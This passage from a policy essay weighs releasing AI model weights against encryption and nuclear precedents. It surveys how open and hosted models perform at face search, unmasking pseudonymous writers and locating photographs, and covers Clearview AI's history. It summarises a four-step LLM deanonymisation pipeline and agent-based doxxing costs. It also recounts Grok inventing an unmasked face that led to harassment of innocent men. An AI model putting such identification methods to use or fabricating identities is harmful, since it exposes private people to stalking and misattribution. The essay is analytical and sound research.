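Within days of the industry letter, Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He was more worried about authoritarian governments building powerful models for war and repression. Such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its security services, so it would not matter whether anyone published the weights.

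His second worry was the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks. He thought open weights could be riskier here because developers can hardly monitor their use and can never withdraw them. He also rejected the letter's suggestion that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He argued that an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory tests before release.

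Requiring models to pass tests before release resembles the government's position in the 1990s in that it sets a condition on release before anyone has done wrong. But the condition is much narrower than key escrow, since a developer whose model passed could publish it without giving the authorities access to anyone's data. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so a model that could unmask pseudonymous writers might still pass.

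Amodei had supported related ideas before he co-founded Anthropic. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which he wrote with 25 others, suggested exploring pre-publication risk assessments and central licensing of access. Another co-author, Peter Eckersley, worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had fought the encryption controls, so opposing those controls did not commit people to publishing everything in AI.

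Other critics reject the comparison with encryption altogether. They call encryption a shield because it hides information, whereas AI can carry out tasks for an attacker. This distinction is less clear than they suggest, since ransomware gangs use encryption to lock victims' files and Hugging Face used AI for defence. A better reason to separate identification from encryption is whose information is at stake.

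Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, argues that open weights discourage investment in the most advanced models. He calls them "inherently decelerationist" for this reason, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which disputes his view. OpenAI had nevertheless supported the industry letter by August, as the blogger Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

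Companies' interests are more divided than in the 1990s, when software companies largely united against export limits. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, while companies that charge for hosted models may lose customers to free ones. If business pressure was the main reason key escrow ended, its effect this time is harder to predict.

### Waiting for harm or grading releases

Alexander is neutral on open weights. He doubts that open release can last, but he would wait for the first serious harm before trying to ban it, because he thinks an attempt now would use up political support and fail. He thinks governments overreact to disasters and so will act quickly after a large AI-assisted hack or a small biological attack. Until then, he believes supporters of open weights deserve a chance to prove him wrong. He quotes their slogan, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI",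 which follows the same formula Zimmermann used about privacy, but he does not discuss encryption.

Alexander's strategy depends on harm that shocks the public, such as a bank hack that makes the news. Unmasking a pseudonymous writer may harm only one person, who may never learn how it happened. Many such cases could accumulate without prompting a response, and a repressive government would not want to respond if its own police were responsible. By the time a democratic government acted, people would already have copies of the models.

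Özcan and colleagues oppose waiting for clear evidence of harm and propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only when they can show that its risks are manageable. They also warn against treating all open models alike. Among the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, and probably a worse one for a small model built for a single task such as matching faces.

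Others who oppose a ban would still set conditions. In August 2026 Tech Policy Press published an argument that a ban would be a terrible idea, but that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Just Security published a proposal for deciding model by model, with a warning that export controls would destroy open access by forcing developers to check their users' identities.

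In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Daniel Commey starts from the point that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. He offers a mathematical way to compare four policies: access that the developer controls, early access for selected defenders before public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

Suppose a model has usefulness *q* to some group, and the group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year. The capability that the group can expect to gain from immediate release, compared with continued restriction, is then, at a date *t* years later:

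expected gain = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

The second factor is the chance that the group would still lack a substitute. In his baseline, Commey uses a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for defenders. These rates mean average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If the model is equally useful to everyone and *q* is set at 1, the gains after one year are:

- sophisticated adversaries: e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39
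- defenders: e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50
- opportunists with no other source: e^0 = 1

Release therefore adds more to the defenders' capabilities than to the state agency's, which supports the industry letter. But it adds most to the capabilities of opportunists, who probably include stalkers without money or technical skill. The calculation doesn't settle the matter, because society may not give equal weight to a unit of defence and a unit of misuse.

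The rates are also assumed, not measured, and Commey found that each of the four policies came out best under some assumptions. Early access gives defenders a head start only if they finish deploying protection before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. Software companies can use that time to repair their products, but it is less clear how someone could prepare for a better face search.

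### What one precedent can prove

Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, asks whether restrictions on open models are more like the controls on nuclear weapons exports or the old controls on public-key cryptography. The choice of example can decide the answer in advance. Encryption controls collapsed, so people who think controls are futile remember that case, while people who want strict controls remember nuclear weapons because few countries have them.

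Suppose governments had tried to control 20 technologies and failed with 5 of them. A writer who took examples only from those 5 would find failure every time, although only 25 percent of the attempts failed. Adding more examples does not help if the writer chooses them the same way, and all three of Muffett's examples are failures. To estimate how often controls work, a researcher would have to choose cases by their features, such as how easily people can copy the technology, before looking at the outcomes.

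Encryption may also come to mind because its defenders tell the story well. A Lawfare article describes Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit as a foundational case in Silicon Valley's imagination. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented him, credits the case with changing the export rules. But most of the former officials and campaigners Jarvis and Martin interviewed about key escrow gave more credit to industry. The export controls plausibly delayed strong encryption in mass-market products for several years, so they were not a complete failure.

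A single case can still help explain how controls fail. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the comparisons did not depend on close similarity. Some supplied concepts, some served as warnings against methods that would not work for AI, and some made ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Encryption can also serve as a warning. Controls on it weakened because software was easy to copy, foreign companies offered substitutes and American companies lost sales. Researchers can check separately whether each cause applies to a face-recognition model.

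### Rival precedents

Participants in the debate cite several other precedents, which point toward different policies. Each has a weakness when applied to identification.

| Precedent | What it would suggest for open weights | Weakness for identification models |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | Publish, so that many people can find and fix flaws | Nobody can fix a correct identification |
| Nuclear technology | License developers, inspect them and control scarce materials | Anyone can copy a finished model |
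| Genetic engineering | Set stricter conditions for riskier work | Conditions on a laboratory do not bind people who download a file |
| Advanced chips | Disputed: tighten controls on computing power, or drop them | Chip controls cannot recall models already in circulation |
| Telecom equipment | Avoid depending on one foreign supplier | The worry is about the buyer, not the person in the photograph |
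| 3D-printed gun files | Courts may let governments restrict a digital file | Police can seize a printed gun, but a search leaves only information |

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) matches precedents to types of AI. He suggests nuclear-style governance for AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, and a model like the internet's for AI with minimal risks. For AI that is easy to obtain but may be very dangerous, he points to genetic engineering and advises caution about governing such AI the way encryption was governed. In the 1970s, biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments and then agreed on safety precautions that were stricter for riskier work. Identification models are easy to obtain, but their danger differs in kind from an epidemic's, so they do not fit neatly into any of his categories.

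Efforts to control nuclear weapons also failed at times. According to Hatz, Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the wartime bomb project, and the first American plan for international control collapsed, partly because the Soviet government saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. The later non-proliferation treaty did better, once the superpowers had a shared interest in limiting the number of nuclear states. This history is better evidence for agreements between rivals than for secrecy, but no comparable agreement on open weights exists.

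People have drawn opposite lessons from chip controls. Amodei thinks they are the most efficient way to stop China from overtaking the United States, while a July 2026 article in Lawfare calls them "a cautionary tale, not a template". On OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures show that Chinese models became popular, but not how much better they would have been with unlimited chips.

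The telecom comparison is about dependence. According to a September 2026 article in Lawfare, Ethiopia gave large network contracts to Chinese suppliers without competition, then needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover its bargaining power. Countries that adopt Chinese open models might face similar trouble, but they could keep running the copies they already had, which gives them more independence than a customer who needs the supplier to maintain a network.

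In 2016 a federal appeals court, with one judge dissenting, refused to block export restrictions on computer files for 3D-printed guns while the files' publisher pursued its lawsuit. Supporters of open weights who cite Bernstein's victory therefore have to explain why courts should treat weights like his encryption code rather than like the gun files.

The encryption and nuclear precedents conflict partly because they concern different parts of AI. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that the analogy with open-source software is too simple, and divide AI systems into components, including computing power, data, source code and model weights. Computing power depends on scarce machines, as nuclear technology depends on scarce materials, but weights can spread as easily as an encryption program. A face-search service also needs a gallery of face images to search, and privacy law may be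 more relevant to controlling that gallery than either precedent.

### Where the sides part

Five disagreements remain whichever precedent people prefer. One is whether open models help defenders or attackers more. The letter's signatories expect them to strengthen defence, while Amodei thinks attackers may benefit more in some fields. Both are thinking mainly of attacks on computers or public health, but in a face search, the person who most needs protection may have no use for the model.

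The sides also disagree about whether anyone can contain a release. Muffett expects controls to leak, while Khawam thinks export controls can still work if applied at the right points in the supply chain. Controls on American companies may also move users elsewhere. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the June 2026 order against Anthropic helped Chinese developers of open-weight alternatives.

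A compromise would need to preserve most of the benefits of open models while limiting misuse. Amodei mentions new training methods that might make open weights safer, and Gomes proposes safeguards in chips. Coin Center objects to requiring any technology to include a control point for the government, much as Zimmermann objected to escrow.

American law has not settled whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. A court might protect publishing a model and still allow punishment for using it to stalk someone.

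Coin Center would rely on that kind of punishment rather than restrict the tools. This is a natural position for people who opposed encryption controls, but it requires the authorities to learn of a crime. The privacy that protects Gladstein's dissident would also hide a stalker's searches, so the police might have nothing to investigate until the stalker arrived at the victim's home.

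## What openly released models can do to identify people

A stalker who wants to search in private needs a model that runs on their own computer and works well enough to be useful. Anyone can download such a model for faces. For pseudonymous writing and photographs, the best published results mostly come from hosted models. Open-weight models have caught up on some of these tests but remain far behind on others.

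### How face search works

A face-recognition model turns a picture of a face into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train it on pictures of many thousands of people, adjusting the weights until two pictures of the same person give similar vectors and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. To compare two faces, the software calculates the cosine similarity of their vectors, a score between −1 and 1 that is higher when the vectors point in closer directions. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold the operator has set.

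A face search repeats this comparison for every face in the gallery. The gallery, not the model, holds the names, so an operator can add a person by storing one labelled photograph, without training the model further.

*Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) collects published results on IJB-C, a standard test with pictures of 3,531 people. Two models that anyone can download recognised 97.55 and 97.25 percent of pairs showing the same person, at a threshold that wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs showing different people.

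Both are specialised models that only compare faces. General-purpose models that can discuss a picture are much worse at this task. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025), the best open general-purpose model recognised only about 50 percent of true pairs at the same rate of false matches. A release rule that covered only large general-purpose models would therefore miss the open models that recognise faces best.

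### Illustration: a gallery of 10 million faces

Suppose an operator searches a gallery of 10 million people with a threshold that produces one false match per million comparisons. The expected number of strangers in each result is:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

A stricter threshold would remove most of the strangers, but it would also miss more true matches. The table combines this calculation with published IJB-C results for one research model.

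| False matches per comparison | True pairs recognised | Strangers expected per search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 97.5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96.4% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 94.7% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 90.4% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | no published figure | 0.1 |

A search can still be useful when its results include ten strangers. If the target is in the gallery, they will often have the highest score, and an operator who knows their age or city can rule out most of the others. The danger is greatest when the target is not in the gallery, because every name on the list is then wrong.

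The published accuracy figures are probably too high. Dai and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of the people in the IJB-C test set also appear in WebFace42M, a large training set whose compilers had tried to remove such overlaps. Models are unusually good at telling apart the faces they trained on, so a test that includes those faces has too few pairs of different people that the model might confuse. As a result, testers set the threshold for declaring a match too low and count too few missed matches.

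To measure the effect, the group tested a model trained on WebFace42M against another collection, then removed the people who seemed to be in both. The rate of missed matches rose 3.6-fold when the threshold allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons, and 13.9-fold when it allowed one in a million. These factors cannot be applied directly to the table, because about 89 percent of the people in that collection overlapped with the training set, far more than in IJB-C. IJB-C is also too small to measure error rates at the strictest thresholds. It contains the equivalent of 2.7 million independent comparisons, which would produce about three false matches at a rate of one in a million, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten.

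Accuracy also depends on picture quality. In a test by NIST, a research model missed 0.34 percent of true pairs among visa photographs and 0.88 percent among pictures from border crossings, both at a rate of one false match in a million. A blurred picture from a street camera would be harder to match than either kind.

### Unmasking a pseudonymous writer

Before language models, large-scale deanonymisation needed structured data. In the best-known case, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film ratings on another site. Their method did not work on ordinary prose, so most pseudonymous writers were safe unless someone was willing to spend hours identifying them.

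Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, published in February, used language models to do the same kind of matching on ordinary posts. Their method has four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and summarises the clues, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. **Search.** Another model turns each summary into a vector, and the software finds the nearest vectors in a gallery of candidates, much as in face search.
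3. **Reason.** A language model compares the shortlisted candidates with the target in detail, then picks one or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The system gives each match a confidence score, so that the operator can discard weak ones.

In the main test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. At 99 percent precision, the full method had a recall of 45.1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for an adapted version of the Netflix method. The search step alone reached 4.4 percent, so most of the gain came from reasoning over the shortlist. At 90 percent precision, the full method's recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew, from 68 percent with 1,000 to 55 percent with 89,000.

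None of the models named in the study had open weights. For the LinkedIn test, the researchers used Google's Gemini to make the vectors, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to choose from the shortlist, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to check the choice. According to the paper, the attack needs only "publicly available models", but these were hosted services that anyone could pay to use. Their developers could have monitored or refused the requests. The researchers doubted that refusals would help much, because each step looks like harmless summarising or ranking.

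In a second experiment, the researchers gave an AI agent, a model that can search the web by itself, summaries of 338 Hacker News users with names and links removed. The agent had no fixed list of candidates to choose from. It correctly identified 226 users, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person for 25, so 90 percent of its identifications were correct. Each profile cost between $1 and $4. The researchers did not disclose which model the agent used, to hinder misuse.

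Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these tests probably overstate recall. They could check an answer only if the user had publicly linked the account to a real name, and such users may hide their identity less carefully than people who need a pseudonym. In other tests they split one person's Reddit history into two artificial accounts, which are likely to resemble each other more than a person's real and secret accounts do. Some of the posts may also have been in the models' training data.

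A smaller test avoided part of this problem by using interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The agent named 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they had no answer key, so that count is uncertain. Recall depends heavily on how much people write. When the researchers matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, they found 3 percent of users whose two profiles shared one film and 48 percent of those whose profiles shared ten or more, at 90 percent precision.

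By October 2026, open-weight models could do similar work. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested 15 model set-ups on 822 artificial interviews based on real people's public biographies. The five best set-ups, all of which could search the web, identified between 47.0 and 48.3 percent of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. These models did about as well as the best of the others tested, but the test did not include the strongest hosted models of that autumn. The people were also easier to identify than most, because they had introduced themselves on Reddit with links to their own pages.

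In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B picked the author of a scientific paper from five candidates 42 percent of the time, using only the title and abstract. That is about twice the 20 percent expected from random guessing. Human judges scored 11 percent, which is below chance, so comparing the model with them makes its result look more impressive than it is.

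### Illustration: targets who are not in the gallery

In the LinkedIn test, every target had a true match in the gallery. Someone investigating anonymous accounts usually can't assume this, and precision falls when most targets have no true match.

Suppose a system has a recall of 45 percent, close to the result above, and wrongly names someone for 0.5 percent of targets who have no match in the gallery. For simplicity, assume it never picks the wrong person when the right one is there. An operator runs it on 10,000 accounts.

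If one target in ten is in the gallery:

correct names = 1,000 × 0.45 = 450

false names = 9,000 × 0.005 = 45

precision = 450 ÷ 495 ≈ 91%

If one target in a hundred is in the gallery:

correct names = 100 × 0.45 = 45

false names = 9,900 × 0.005 = 49.5

precision = 45 ÷ 94.5 ≈ 48%

The same system goes from being right nine times in ten to being wrong slightly more than half the time. The operator may not notice, because the confidence scores look the same in both cases and nobody knows in advance how many targets are in the gallery.

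Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method with a stricter threshold would still find 9 percent of the users who had one, at 90 percent precision. That estimate is uncertain because it requires roughly one false alarm per million people without a match, and the experiment included only 5,000 such people, too few to measure so low a rate.

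### Locating a photograph

Early geolocation systems divided the world into cells and predicted which cell a picture came from, or copied the coordinates of the most similar picture in a database. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can instead combine clues such as the language of a sign, road markings, architecture and plants. They can often suggest a place without a database because they learned some geography in training.

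Web tools can supply information that a model lacks. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that judges how hard a picture is to locate and, if necessary, looks for similar pictures online and reads the pages around them. With this evidence, the agent answered "unknown" less than half as often. They built it on hosted models.

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models in August 2025. On pictures resembling social media posts, the best closed model, GPT-4.1, came within 1 km of where the picture was taken 61 percent of the time. The best open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-72B, did so 36 percent of the time. About 85 percent of these pictures contained text, such as shop signs. On ordinary street views from around the world, GPT-4.1 came within 100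 km only 11.6 percent of the time.

These results are dated, but later tests also found a gap. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined questions about countries with harder ones about streets. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) used street pictures from 109 sites in 30 cities that attract tourists, and separated the sites that models could usually locate from those they could not.

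| Test | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Grainge and colleagues, 2025: social-media-like pictures, within 1 km | GPT-4.1, 61% | Qwen-2.5-72B, 36% |
| Qian and colleagues, 2025: countries and streets, combined score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56% | GLM-4.5V, 35% |
| Zhang and Wang, 2026: easier city sites, within 1 km | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 92% | Qwen3-VL 235B, 70% |
| Zhang and Wang, 2026: harder city sites, within 1 km | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 47% | Qwen3-VL 235B and 8B, 8% |

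The open model was useful when the scene had clear clues and nearly useless otherwise. Size made little difference. A version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion weights, small enough for a good home computer, located 64 percent of the pictures from the easier sites, compared with 70 percent for the version with 235 billion.

Open models come closer to closed ones when a rough location is enough. In *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the open Qwen3-VL-30B placed 31.0 percent of the pictures in the Im2GPS3k test within 10 km of their true location, against 32.6 percent for GPT-5.2, and it was slightly ahead at 200 km. But *SpotAgent* (2026) reports that the same open model placed only 10.9 percent within 1 km on that test. GPT-4.1 had reached 19.1 percent about six months earlier, although the prompts differed. *Learning to Wander* (2026) also describes a narrowing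 gap, with Gemini 2.5 Pro still ahead. Knowing the right region might help a government sort anonymous pictures by area, but a stalker would need to know the street to find someone's home.

Anyone who downloads an open model can also fine-tune it for the task. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights that, after fine-tuning, named the right city for 55.8 percent of pictures, compared with 43.9 percent for the larger Qwen3-VL-30B. The fine-tuned model also beat the closed models in the comparison, but the researchers used their own test set, which may have suited their model.

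Hosted models have meanwhile become much better at locating street scenes. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) tested models on 500 pictures taken from cars in European cities. Gemini 3.1 Pro located 55 percent of them to within 1 km and GPT-5.2 located 26 percent, so two closed models can differ as much as a closed model and an open one.

Accuracy also varies by region. Qian and colleagues found that models scored 42.7 percent higher on pictures from YouTube videos, mostly of Europe and America, than on pictures from a Chinese video site. An average score may therefore understate the risk to people in places where models are more accurate.

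### Recognising the photographer instead of the place

*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) showed that common geolocation tests partly measure how well a system recognises photographers. In four of the five tests checked, between 56 and 98 percent of the pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the data that specialised systems train on or search. One photographer's pictures often share a camera, a style and a region, so a system can find the place by recognising the photographer.

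The researchers rebuilt the reference data for a large street-view test so that no photographer had pictures in both the reference data and the test set. As a control, they removed the same number of pictures at random. Separating the photographers lowered three specialised systems' accuracy at naming the country by 27 to 39 percentage points, while random removal changed it by about one point at most.

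After the correction, the specialised system PLONK fell from first place, with 74 percent, to fourth, with 47 percent, on a sample of 5,000 street views. The top two places went to hosted general-purpose models that used none of the reference data, Gemini 3.8 Flash with 66 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol with 58 percent. The open-weight Qwen2.5-VL scored 38 percent in its 7-billion-parameter version and 35 percent in its 32-billion-parameter version. On a second test, using pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, Gemini located 24 percent of the pictures to within 1 km, and the better Qwen model located 3 percent.

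The corrected results suggest that the gap between research tools and the best hosted models is larger than specialised systems had made it look. They are weaker evidence about open-weight models in general, because Qwen2.5-VL was an old model by November 2026. Im2GPS3k, the test on which newer open models looked strongest, shares no photographers with the usual training data. But its 2,997 pictures came from only 198 photographers, so a few people's habits can sway the result.

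The flaw in the tests also points to a risk for people trying to hide. If a system can link a new picture to older ones by the same photographer, it may reveal a location that the new picture alone would not.

### What the weights leave out

A skilled investigator would notice most of the clues in these experiments, but models have made it cheaper to follow them up for thousands of people. At $1 to $4 a profile, the 338 Hacker News searches would have cost between $338 and $1,352, or about $1.50 to $6 for each correct name. At the same prices, 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000, which a company or police force could easily afford. Someone who runs an open-weight model pays for a computer instead of paying the developer, and no developer sees the requests.

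A model still needs information about the people it is meant to identify. A face-recognition model can match two pictures of the same stranger, but it cannot name that person without a gallery of labelled photos. Control of these galleries therefore matters as much as possession of the model's weights.

For text, the web can serve as the gallery. When Wen and Li turned off web search, three open-weight models still identified 15 to 28 percent of the interviewees from what they had learned in training. Kimi K3 gave a high-confidence name for 12 percent of the interviews without search and 39 percent with it, and more than 93 percent of those names were correct in both cases.

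Web access helps less consistently with photographs. Qian and colleagues found that it improved scores by an average of 6.5 percent when models had to find a street and could look up signs and shop names. When the pictures had few clues and the models only had to choose the country, GPT-4o's score fell by 13.2 percent with web access.

The most capable hosted models can now name some writers from a single text alone, without a gallery or a web search. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It also gave the right username for 69 percent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

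This worked only for people whose writing was likely to be in the training data. Another hosted model, Claude Opus 5.5, failed to identify the author of any of 91 stories by writers it had rated as unknown to it. Open-weight models did much worse on a related task, judging whether a person or an AI had supplied a text's words, and which had supplied its ideas. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, got both answers right for 63 percent of documents, compared with 91 percent for Fable 5.2.

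If an open-weight model learns to recognise writers as well as Fable 5.2 does, its weights will contain part of the gallery. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old posts does not remove them from a model that has already trained on them. The developer of a hosted model could at least retire it, but a writer could not remove their style from copies that other people had downloaded.

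## Who gains and who is exposed when identification spreads

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) represented Daniel Bernstein against the encryption controls, but it has called for a ban on police use of face recognition. In a podcast from EFF (2024), its executive director, Cindy Cohn, judged technologies by who benefits if they work and who suffers if they fail. Encryption does well on this test because the person who encrypts a message gets the privacy and usually loses most if the cipher breaks. In a face search, the searcher benefits and the person in the photograph bears the risk. A stalker can use a correct match to find that person, and the police can pursue them because of a wrong one.

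People also can't replace a face the way they can replace a stolen key, and they rarely foresee how someone will use their photos. The payment app Venmo made profile pictures public by default and showed live transactions on its home page. Hoan Ton-That, who co-founded the face-search company Clearview AI, wrote a program that visited the page every few seconds and copied the pictures, collecting millions of faces. EFF had campaigned against Venmo's defaults, but its staff worried about strangers reading the transactions and hardly discussed the photos.

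### How Clearview began

A Clearview user uploads a picture of a stranger and gets links to other pages where the same face appears, often with a name. Kashmir Hill, the *New York Times* reporter who exposed the company in January 2020, told an audience at UVA Law that Clearview's gallery had grown from 3 billion faces in 2019 to 40 billion. Many of those faces belong to the same people.

Before Clearview, Ton-That made Facebook quizzes and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people's heads. In Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, Hill explained that programmers had shared face-recognition algorithms online and that websites did little to stop bulk copying of photos. According to Daily Maverick (2023), Clearview's founders started with open-source tools and greatly improved them. Open code therefore helped the company start, but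 does not explain all of the product's later accuracy.

One face-recognition program that newcomers could download at the time was Carnegie Mellon University's OpenFace. In *OpenFace*, Amos, Ludwiczuk and Satyanarayanan (2016) noted a large accuracy gap between public and private systems. They built their program from a paper by Google researchers, using public software and photo collections, and wanted to help people with cognitive impairments. Amos's project page said the team did not support uses that "violate privacy and security", but people who downloaded the code could ignore this. Open face recognition can also protect privacy. Carnegie Mellon's *RTFace* later used the program to blur chosen people's faces in live video.

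Google and Facebook had built technology similar to Clearview's but kept it to themselves. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said it was the only technology Google had built and decided to withhold, because of what a dictator might do with it. In a passage quoted in C4DT's *Book Review*, Hill calls Clearview's achievement "ethical arbitrage" rather than a scientific breakthrough, meaning that the company did what more cautious firms would not.

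Some early aims of Clearview AI's founders were political. According to The Tynan Files' *Facial recognition*, Hill's book describes the company's forerunner, Smartcheckr, as a potential tool to "identify and root out extreme liberals". An early version was used to screen guests at a party for Trump's election victory and keep out at least two anti-fascist activists. HuffPost reported that Charles Johnson, an early associate, told a source the technology could identify undocumented immigrants. In *Your Face Belongs to Us*, Hill told Hendrix (2023) that billionaires were among the first to try the app. Police became customers almost by accident, after a former New York officer vetted the app for a property company.

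Clearview also sells its algorithm without the photo gallery, and customers can run it on their own machines, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview CEO pitches developer focus as key to Consent facial recognition success*. Paying customers can therefore get some of the privacy of an open-weight model from a closed product.

### From published research to surveillance

Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues looked for the same path from research to surveillance across computer vision. They analysed more than 19,000 papers published at a conference in the field between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. The number of papers contributing to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s, according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025). In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the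 patents extracted data about people.

The fivefold rise is a count, so it may partly reflect growth in the conference. Extracting data about people is broader than identifying them, since a driverless car, for example, must detect pedestrians but doesn't need to know their names. A patent also doesn't prove that anyone built the product. The study is still good evidence that surveillance developers draw on open research, which they can do even if nobody publishes a model's weights.

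### What governments and companies already have

Restricting open models may therefore not affect the most powerful users. Clearview works with thousands of police departments and has contracts with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, according to PBS's *Will Big Tech End Privacy as We Know It*. In 2023 Ton-That said US police had run nearly a million searches, as Reason's *Is Facial Recognition a Useful Public Safety Tool or Something Sinister?* reports. BuzzFeed News found that, for a time, almost any officer could get a free trial.

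These users can turn the tools on their critics. When Hill began investigating Clearview, the company set an alert on her face. If an officer searched her photo, Clearview called and told the officer not to talk to her. Madison Square Garden, a New York arena, installed face recognition for security and later used it to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing its owner. If only governments and companies have such tools, the public cannot use them to check abuses of power.

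In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the debate over releasing weights concentrates on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglects how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and targeting. They cite systems that used personal data to help choose targets in Gaza. They want developers to stop training general-purpose models on personal data. Their argument shows why withholding weights does little to restrain a state that has its own data and systems. But it doesn't follow that giving the public similar tools would restrain the state either.

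### Identifying officials, soldiers and criminals

In January 2026 a masked agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, refused to identify the agent. "We are not going to expose the name of this officer," a spokeswoman told PolitiFact (2026). ICE had itself used Clearview, mainly in its investigations division, according to records that EPIC (2025) obtained.

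Users of the social network X asked Grok, a hosted chatbot made by xAI, to remove an ICE agent's mask from a video still. Grok cannot see behind a mask, so it invented a face. As NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) recounts, the picture spread with the name Steve Grove, though it was unclear where the name came from. Angry strangers attacked the Facebook page of a Missouri gun-shop owner named Steven Grove, who resembled the invented face. Others targeted another Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*.

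A federal court filing about an earlier incident contained the agent's real name, Jonathan Ross, and the incident matched details that Vice President JD Vance had given in public. Visual investigations by Bellingcat, a group that analyses public images and records, and *The New York Times* contradicted the official account of the shooting, according to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026). Court records and video did more to hold the agent accountable than the AI image did.

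Grok generated a picture instead of searching a gallery, so its failure is weak evidence about real face search. But running a face search on the invented picture could have done further damage, because it would have returned photos of real people who happened to look like it.

Face search has identified soldiers and criminals. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Clearview gave Ukraine free access to its service. Ukrainian officials used it to look for Russian spies and to identify dead Russian soldiers, then sent photographs of the bodies to the soldiers' families, hoping to turn Russians against the war. Many people found this use disturbing. In the United States, a Homeland Security officer used Clearview to search for a man in a picture of child sexual abuse and found him in the background of someone else's Instagram photo, behind a counter at a bodybuilding convention. The officer traced him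 through the company that ran the counter, and police arrested him. Both cases show large benefits from face search, but governments did the searching, with a closed service.

Citizens who wanted to identify police officers could search a much smaller gallery. Suppose a watchdog group has photographs of a city's 1,000 officers and a model that wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of different people. The table compares the group's search with a search for a stranger among 10 million residents.

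| Gallery | Calculation | False matches expected per search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 police officers | 1,000 ÷ 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 million residents | 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 | 100 |

The watchdog group might not be able to buy Clearview's service, and could use an open-weight model instead. But the same model would also work with the gallery of residents. The group would still lack the government's licence photos, mug shots and street cameras, so releasing the weights would only partly reduce the government's advantage.

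### Documented harms

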